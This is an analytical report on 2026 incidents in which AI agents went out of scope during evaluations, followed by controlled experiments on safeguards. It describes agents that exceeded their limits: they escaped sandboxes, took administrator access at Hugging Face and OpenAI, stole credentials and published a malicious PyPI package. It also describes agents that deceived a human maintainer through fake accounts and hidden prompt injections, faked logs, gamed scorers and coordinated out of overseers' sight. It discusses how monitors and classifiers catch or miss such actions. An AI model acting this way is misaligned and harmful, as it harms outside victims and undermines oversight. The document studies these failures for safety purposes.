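OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face through a different attack, on its own systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents in a later run were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. They gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity.

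While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, nine days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering its own break-in. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its records. Early that day, OpenAI's responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

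### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents' main motive was to find solutions online instead of solving the tasks themselves. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra think that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

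In public use, most customers' tasks have no stored answer for an agent to steal. But many have some kind of check, such as the automated tests that a coding agent's work has to pass. An agent that has learned to study the checker when a task looks hopeless could do the same on a customer's task.

These agents understood the rules, whereas Anthropic's models had partly misunderstood theirs. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on "target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is overreach in METR's sense. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it amounted to social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A scan of all the transcripts found between three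 and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, and coordinating agents recruited volunteers from those with little budget left. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training led them to improvise other channels.

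### Causes peculiar to the test

The cyber classifiers were off. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the safeguards in its products would have flagged or prevented most of the dangerous actions. The investigators also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of them, but they didn't examine this.

ExploitGym also contains many impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its tasks (22%), and these dominated discussion on the board. ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share at 30–40%. Both figures may be right, since an agent can sometimes capture a flag without using the specified vulnerability. Customers set impossible tasks too, but it's hard to think of one who would give thousands of agents a batch in which at least a fifth of the tasks can't be done.

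Some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets (the amount of text a model may produce while working on a problem) than OpenAI's products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board, which is decent evidence that the budget was a cause, though harder tasks also lead agents to use more of it. The gap between these budgets and those in products may not last, because companies compete to sell agents that can work for longer.

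About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research prototype, which only a few OpenAI staff used. This is probably the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about products from the incident. However, the prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model. It differed in its training, whose goals included persistence and collaboration between agents. Another prototype, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming product Astra, also misbehaved. On 19 July it found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

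### Causes a product could share

Customers pay for persistence. OpenAI calls it crucial for complex work and found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The agents turned to forbidden methods more often as time went on. A company can't train persistence away without making its product worse at long jobs.

The habits that training rewarded are more worrying. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. It got into the place where the copy was stored, handed in the original program and received full reward. In another task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, though the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned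 a reward.

Each such reward makes the behaviour more likely next time. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common over one of the training runs behind the prototype. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent during that run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says it trains at too large a scale to easily guarantee that every task has a proper solution. A model trained for release could pick up the same habits in the same way.

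GPT-5.6 Sol provides the most direct link to public use because customers were using the same model, though with safeguards on. One Sol agent repeated the prototype's technique and ran code on a Hugging Face production worker. Another used a stolen credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. So a commercially available model attacked a real company without being asked to, but it used methods and credentials that the prototype's agents had supplied. We don't know whether Sol agents would have started a similar attack on their own.

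The investigators' figures allow a rough comparison of the two models. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts found in a search for the board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, then 35 took part, or about 29% of the Sol agents on the board. The same calculation gives about 62% for the prototype. Sol may therefore have been less inclined to join in, although its agents would also have had less opportunity if they ran at a different time or for a shorter period.

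Neither figure is a rate for Sol in general. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. An agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with the others. Most customers' agents will never have such contact, but they could if a company runs hundreds of them on shared systems.

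### How well the earlier signs predicted July

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. It's hard to call the combination unexpected when agents had already produced it in May and June. OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July, and agents had a new one two days later. "Rare" is easier to defend. OpenAI had trained the prototype while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open, so the July agents may have been repeating something they had learned. Models without that history might be much less likely to do the same.

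The signs from training predicted very well what kind of behaviour would occur in July and what route the agents would take. By the end of May, agents had attacked Artifactory, built a message board, escaped to the internet and used strangers' Hugging Face logins, and agents did all four again in July. The signs predicted severity much less well. Nothing in May had come close to administrator access at another company, although the takeover of Artifactory in June had shown that agents could gain that level of access inside OpenAI.

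Nobody knows how often such signs come before a serious incident. OpenAI picked these out afterwards from a review of millions of runs, when it already knew what to look for. If agents often leave odd notes in shared storage and no serious incident follows, a note is a poor warning sign. An administrator takeover is surely a better one, but nobody has published a count of either.

Training and evaluation were also similar, because the models were closely related, the environments were nearly the same, and neither setting had a product's safeguards. The case is therefore good evidence that misbehaviour carries over from one internal setting to another, and it gives some reason to worry about internal deployment. It is weaker evidence about customers' use, which differs in all three respects.

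A prediction is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert reached staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

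OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, but within days agents had found other ways through Artifactory. This fits the view of researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The independent investigation and its limits

Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. The central figures are based on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators believe contains a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

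OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also left out three questions that matter a great deal for prediction: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own account is the only source on the training history. OpenAI had also shut down and encrypted the prototype, so the investigators couldn't run it with one condition changed to see whether the behaviour went away.

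The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second Sol agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

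The records weren't entirely reliable, because agents had faked some of the logged commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, meant to help the agents eventually fool the scorer. The investigators also found little evidence of agents trying to hide from humans. That is one of the more reassuring findings, but it depends heavily on Sol's reading.

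Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators get only days to read the documents. The investigators have not replied directly, but their earlier report answers part of his criticism. They took no payment from OpenAI, apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that wanting to keep companies willing to share such information had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but wrote, "we stand by our substantive claims".

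Wildeford's objection seems right about the scope but weaker on the basic facts. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and its records matched OpenAI's on the stolen credentials. The agents' motives and the extent of their deception are less certain, because the evidence comes from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI used its own model for most of the reading. The list of precursors may also be incomplete, since Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had run a separate message board on a German wiki, which the company had apparently decided not to disclose.

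## Case reports: Anthropic's reviewed test runs and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber exercise

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been closed. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and halted its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the first three incidents. Each came from a capture-the-flag exercise run with Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. It also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a software flaw to get out.

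### How Anthropic's models responded to a real internet

The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, noted that the website was real, and attacked the company. It downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs, and in all four it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

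Mythos 5 had to hack a different fictional company. It found a document telling the company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company's machines to install it. Early on it wrote that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, because the date was 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine.

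Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to buy a phone number with payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Anthropic thinks that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, so the harm was probably smaller than one would expect from 15 affected systems. But one of these scanners leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. It had mistaken the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

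An internal research model, the newest of the three, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine online and used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real. After running tests, it concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

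In July Anthropic found it mildly encouraging that the newest model had behaved best. It then reran that model from the point where the model had stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic missed at first, happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. Eventually it broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

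A working option to give up might have prevented two of these incidents. In every rerun where Anthropic added one to the research model's instructions and promised no penalty for using it, the model abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target. This supports the sceptics, because an agent in a product can usually tell the customer that it's stuck. An option to give up doesn't help with an agent that still sees a way forward, as Mythos 5 did.

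### AISI's exercise and the maintainer who refused

The UK institute's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Agents went out of scope in 10 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Sol routed its attack tools through public tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet.

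Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to attack a software project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent chose the project after researching possible targets online and finding a developer whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the sandbox's network records. It wrongly inferred that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

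The agent created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed a change to one of the developer's projects, myNetwork. The change contained code for installing malware. The agent also posted a bug report in another of the developer's projects, with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI coding assistant. It emailed two developers, and some of the emails included malicious downloads.

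Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent altered its code, denied the accusation and had a second fake account vouch for it. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026), shows that the agent planned in its reasoning to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that it would seem independent. This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

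AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because it depended on people being vigilant. That seems right for the myNetwork case. The maintainer refused the code only after a stranger pointed out the malware, and most small projects presumably can't count on such a warning.

AISI's own security team noticed the incident on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It shut down all the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

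Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but they explain the lying less well. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen such severe deception of a real person without prompting.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login so that other agents on the same challenge could use it, and later left them instructions for coordinating. OpenAI's agents had also improvised a way to share logins and advice, so the behavior isn't specific to one company's training. None of the incidents in Anthropic's own test runs involved coordination between agents.

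### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic's evaluations | AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access; set no limits on where to look for the flag | Did not say what was forbidden online; some runs had the prompt for an easier challenge |
| Safeguards | No cyber classifiers or usual monitoring; safety training kept | No cyber classifiers; no live monitoring designed for the runs |
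| Belief about reality | Mythos 5 and the research model called the internet simulated; Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed permission; Opus 4.6 took its targets for part of the exercise | Mythos 5 thought GitHub was probably real but treated its developers as part of the exercise |
| Effect on outsiders | Break-ins, stolen data and credentials, a deleted account, a malicious package on 15 systems | Fake accounts, deceptive emails and malicious code; no known harm |
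| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a later review; PyPI's security checks removed the package | A student and the maintainer; AISI's security team |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that treating the summer's disclosures as one problem would lead to the wrong remedies, because different controls had failed. It also noted that none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. This is good advice for securing test environments, but the differences between the two cases are also useful for prediction, because Mythos 5 took part in both. One tester had told it that it had no internet access, while the other had knowingly given it access. Both times it tried to plant malicious code in public software and explained away signs that the people it was dealing with were real, so the false statement in the first tester's prompt can't fully explain its behavior.

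### What a false belief excuses

In July, Anthropic treated the models' belief that they were in a simulation as a large part of their excuse. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it then blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour, and by September it had dropped its July view.

Even if we accept the models' stated reasoning, the belief that they were in a simulation explains only part of what happened. That belief was central in two of the seven runs, one by Mythos 5 and one by the research model. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model came to recognise that the company was real, and Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated.

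A false belief is a good excuse if the agent would have acted differently had it known the truth. A locksmith who opens the wrong house because the client gave the wrong address is less to blame than one who would have opened it anyway. Anthropic could test whether its models have this excuse by editing the transcripts to reveal the truth and rerunning the models from that point.

The reruns reflect fairly well on the research model. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every rerun, and when the statement said that the internet was simulated, it never did. So its belief about whether the situation was real affected whether it stopped. But the model hadn't formed that belief very carefully. A separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the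 original run.

Whether Mythos 5 stated that the target might be real had much less to do with how it acted. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. Adding realistic evidence raised the share of reruns in which it stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

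Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on its belief about permission. In 75% of its answers it described itself as authorised to access the company's system, but whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it answered that its actions weren't permitted. In unedited reruns it interacted with the real site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference, but a banner prohibiting access cut the figure to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

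AISI judged Mythos 5 more harshly after a later investigation. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

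After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. Another, which was circular, was that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because no responsible organiser would let Mythos 5 attack one. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. If the model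 had only been confused, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

Other models had a milder form of the same problem. Six of the seven models compared, all but Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked more simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. All of these reruns also begin partway through an attack, so they measure an agent's willingness to continue better than its willingness to start.

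Anthropic and AISI have different evidence on where the bias comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they concede their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found milder examples of the bias in its training records, but these examples didn't become more frequent as training went on, which counts against a simple version of that theory.

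Anthropic identified one decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when the task was impossible. Staff found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one, expecting customers to prefer it too. It now considers this a mistake. The choice is a reason to doubt that products will behave better than test models, because here the wish to please customers probably made the model's behaviour worse.

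Anthropic's operational explanation is still partly right, because no outsider would have been harmed if Irregular's machines had been offline. But that gives little reassurance about public use, where customers deliberately connect agents to the internet.

### Could an agent in public use make the same mistake?

Few customers tell their agents that the internet is simulated, so the exact misunderstanding in Anthropic's tests should be rare. But agents sometimes treat real work as a simulation without being told that it is one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure for simulation awareness of 0.76%, or about one case in 130, in traffic from internal deployment, where agents were doing real work. The figure doesn't measure how often such an agent then did anything harmful, and most ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for harm.

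Anthropic suspects that training on mock websites may encourage this habit. In one such task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, but decided to go ahead because it was in a sandbox. It was correct about the sandbox, but a model that learns to treat "this is probably a test" as permission could act the same way when that guess is wrong.

Opus 4.7's mistake seems even easier to make in an ordinary job. The model assumed that it was allowed to use a system because it could reach it and the name was right. An office assistant that finds a colleague's password in a shared folder could reason the same way, even if it never considered whether it was in a simulation. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies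 if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

Anthropic gives some partners, a group between the testers and the general public, access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. In August it was still developing rules for them. The argument that a product's filters would have stopped the behaviour doesn't apply to these partners. Mythos 5 also performed worst in both investigations.

### Other disclosures and the limits of case reports

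Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Meta's account of a problem in an outside company's cyber evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and an NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes four major developers with reported incidents. Smaller companies had seen related behaviour earlier, including Horizon3.ai's breakout in 2019 and the Armadin agent that kept searching for flags. It is therefore hard to attribute all of these incidents to one company's training.

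The cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Anthropic's four cases all came from exercises built by the same partner, with the same false statement about internet access. Anthropic also looked for cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the reports cluster in the summer of 2026 partly because that is when companies checked, although the behaviour went back at least to January.

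A full transcript often shows how an incident happened, but it is a much less reliable guide to what usually happens, even for the same model in the same situation. For example, anyone who read only the original transcript from Anthropic's research model would have expected the model to stop, but it mostly didn't. Reruns can correct that kind of error, but only for the situation the testers chose.

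Readers also depend on how carefully companies investigate and what they decide to publish. In July, Anthropic described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data in the Opus 4.7 case, but didn't mention the deleted account or the fourth incident. Some later corrections were in Anthropic's favour. It revised the number of systems the research model had entered from several to one, and the time the package stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. Haste explains much of this, but a first account is not a safe basis for a forecast.

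The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. AISI is unlikely to have had that motive, since it sells no models and published its own mistakes. Outsiders can also confirm part of its account. Demir saw the attack himself, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service.

Under-reporting is a more serious worry. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins, so without the review, they might never have been discovered. If a customer's agent did something similar, the public might never hear of it. AISI's statement that there is no clear indication of such activity outside testing is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The evidence is somewhat stronger for attacks that are easy to notice, like the one on myNetwork, which a stranger noticed while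 the agent was still at work.

METR is due to review both cases independently. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, gives it an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and the right to hear confidential information from staff. That access is considerably broader than what OpenAI gave its investigators. AISI was still sharing its transcripts with METR in November.

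## Controlled experiments: how behaviour changes with safeguards, instructions and awareness of testing

In the July incidents, hard tasks, missing filters and misleading instructions often occurred together, so it's difficult to tell how much each contributed. Controlled experiments can help by changing one condition and keeping the others fixed. Those published so far are mostly about how likely an agent is to overreach in a tempting situation and how likely safeguards are to stop it.

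### Putting the safeguards back

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it usually gives research models with the harness and system prompt of a released product, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The rate of compromise in the product's setup could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the research prompts.

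This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that products are much safer than the test conditions. But it counts against Mitchell's view that the agents hacked because someone asked them to, because the agents had hacking tasks in both setups and in one setup they almost always left outside systems alone.

The size of the drop is less certain. OpenAI attributes it to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its technical report and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. The phrase "could fall" also suggests that the ratio is the best result rather than the average. OpenAI gave the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and the number of runs needed to establish such a large drop depends on the original rate. By the rule of three, n runs without an attack put an upper limit of 3/n on the attack rate. If the rate without the product's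 setup is p, showing a hundredfold drop therefore takes at least 300/p attack-free runs with the setup, which is 600 runs if p is 50% and 3,750 if p is 8%.

OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we don't know which had the larger effect. The reruns by Anthropic and AISI suggest that clear instructions matter a lot, though AISI's "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut Mythos 5's attacks only about eightfold. If the prompt was also the main cause in OpenAI's experiment, customers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models and write their own prompts may not get the same protection.

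OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs. The reviewer either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran it on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. That may well be enough to stop a long attack, which needs many dangerous actions. If the reviewer had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, an agent would have about a one in ten million chance of getting ten in a row past it.

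The reviewer's misses are unlikely to be independent. If it regularly misjudges one type of action, an agent that keeps trying after a block may find an action of that type. A recorded run can't show this, because the agent in it can't respond to a block by trying something else. A customer can also approve an action that the reviewer has flagged.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as well. This is less informative, because nearly everything an agent does in ExploitGym is hacking. The classifiers might have stopped the whole exercise without distinguishing attacks on the assigned target from attacks on Hugging Face. They could do worse with an agent that starts from an ordinary task, like the one that attacked Artifactory in May during a spreadsheet task.

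All of these tests covered a failure that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had such safeguards in its products before July, so it probably didn't tailor them to this attack, but it did choose this attack to test them on. The safeguards may do much worse on a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Where the safeguards are missing

Some users don't have the safeguards that the sceptical argument assumes. OpenAI says that its own research workloads often lack them. AISI can switch off developers' filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted people and organisations and has looser restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can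 also use a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1, but without direct access to the model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, seem less dangerous for now than the best closed ones. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and reported in July that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. If OpenAI is right that open models will soon match the ones in its incident, their weaker capability will limit harm only for a short time.

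The hundredfold drop is therefore relevant to most customers but not to these groups. These groups are much smaller, but they probably do more of the work in which agents get hacking tools and difficult targets.

### Ordinary tasks in a weakened sandbox

OpenAI's experiment changed the safeguards but kept the hacking tasks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic evaluation that gave Claude models routine tasks instead of hacking tasks, in deliberately weakened sandboxes. For each task, something outside the sandbox would have helped the model finish.

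Recent models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases across 26 environments and misused what they found 0.6% to 1.6% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). If both figures are shares of all cases, roughly 2% to 8% of the agents that got out went on to misuse something. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say that earlier models behaved badly outside the sandbox far more often.

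Agents can leave a sandbox without being prompted to hack, but they need a weak sandbox and a reason to leave. Every Siren test included both, so its rates show how often agents reach outside under those conditions, which customers will encounter much less often. Reaching outside also isn't always overreach, because an agent may use an open connection without knowing that the operator meant to forbid it.

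That may be why simple measures helped so much. O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules to the model and gave it tools for reporting weaknesses. Such measures cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. At best, this would lower the rate from between 21% and 32% to about 1%. The drop is smaller than OpenAI's, but it may be a better guide to most products because the tasks were ordinary. It also fits Anthropic's earlier finding that its research model reliably gave up once it had an approved way to do so. In both experiments, the agent had something acceptable to do when it found a problem. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, which checks agents' actions before they run in many of its products.

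### Harder tasks and longer runs

In the July case, OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks or larger reasoning budgets. To the extent that OpenAI set the budgets itself, this resembles an experiment, but the agents shared a system and influenced one another, which makes the effect of the budgets harder to isolate.

Longer runs can raise the risk even if the agent's tendencies never change, because it simply gets more chances. If the probability of overreach is q in each hour, the probability over t hours is

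1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of overreaching in each hour (q = 1%), its chance of overreaching at least once is 21% over a day and 52% over three days. The same model could therefore look about fifty times worse in a three-day test than in a one-hour session. In the July runs, q probably rose over time because the agents turned increasingly to forbidden methods, so the true difference may be larger.

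This partly supports the sceptics, since most customers' sessions are presumably much shorter than the July runs. But a company can infer little from a good record in short sessions about what will happen when it sells longer ones. Comparing rates per hour of work would be fairer than comparing rates per run, though I know of no developer that publishes an hourly rate.

Cheating can greatly distort results on long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of Sol's ability.

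In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

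METR published this on 26 June, about two weeks before some Sol agents joined an attack whose main purpose was to get round a scorer. The evaluation therefore gave fair warning of the kind of behaviour to expect from Sol, but much less warning of how serious it would be. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a different model.

Agents other than Sol also cheat on hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that, across several companies' agents, at least 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks involved cheating. If 50 of 100 runs appeared to succeed, at least eight of those 50 would have involved cheating, along with an unknown number of the failed runs. The figure is useful to a customer who wants to know how often finished work is not what it seems, but less useful for predicting attacks on outsiders, because most cheating is much milder. OpenAI says the vast majority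 of the cheating it sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

### The same hacking tasks, different models

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July, compares five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules and served as a shortcut to the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the records, and AISI treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

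All five models cheated some of the time. AISI ran 475 tests per model, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be 67 of those tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 17%. The methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

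AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. It thinks how a developer trains the model matters more. This weakens one reason to expect public harm, which is that more capable models might overreach more often. However, a more capable model can do more damage each time it overreaches.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 simulated scenarios. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty, tended to do well on most others. This gives some support to treating a bad result in one test as a warning about a different situation. But the scenarios were conversations with simulated tools, and the researchers didn't vary one condition at a time.

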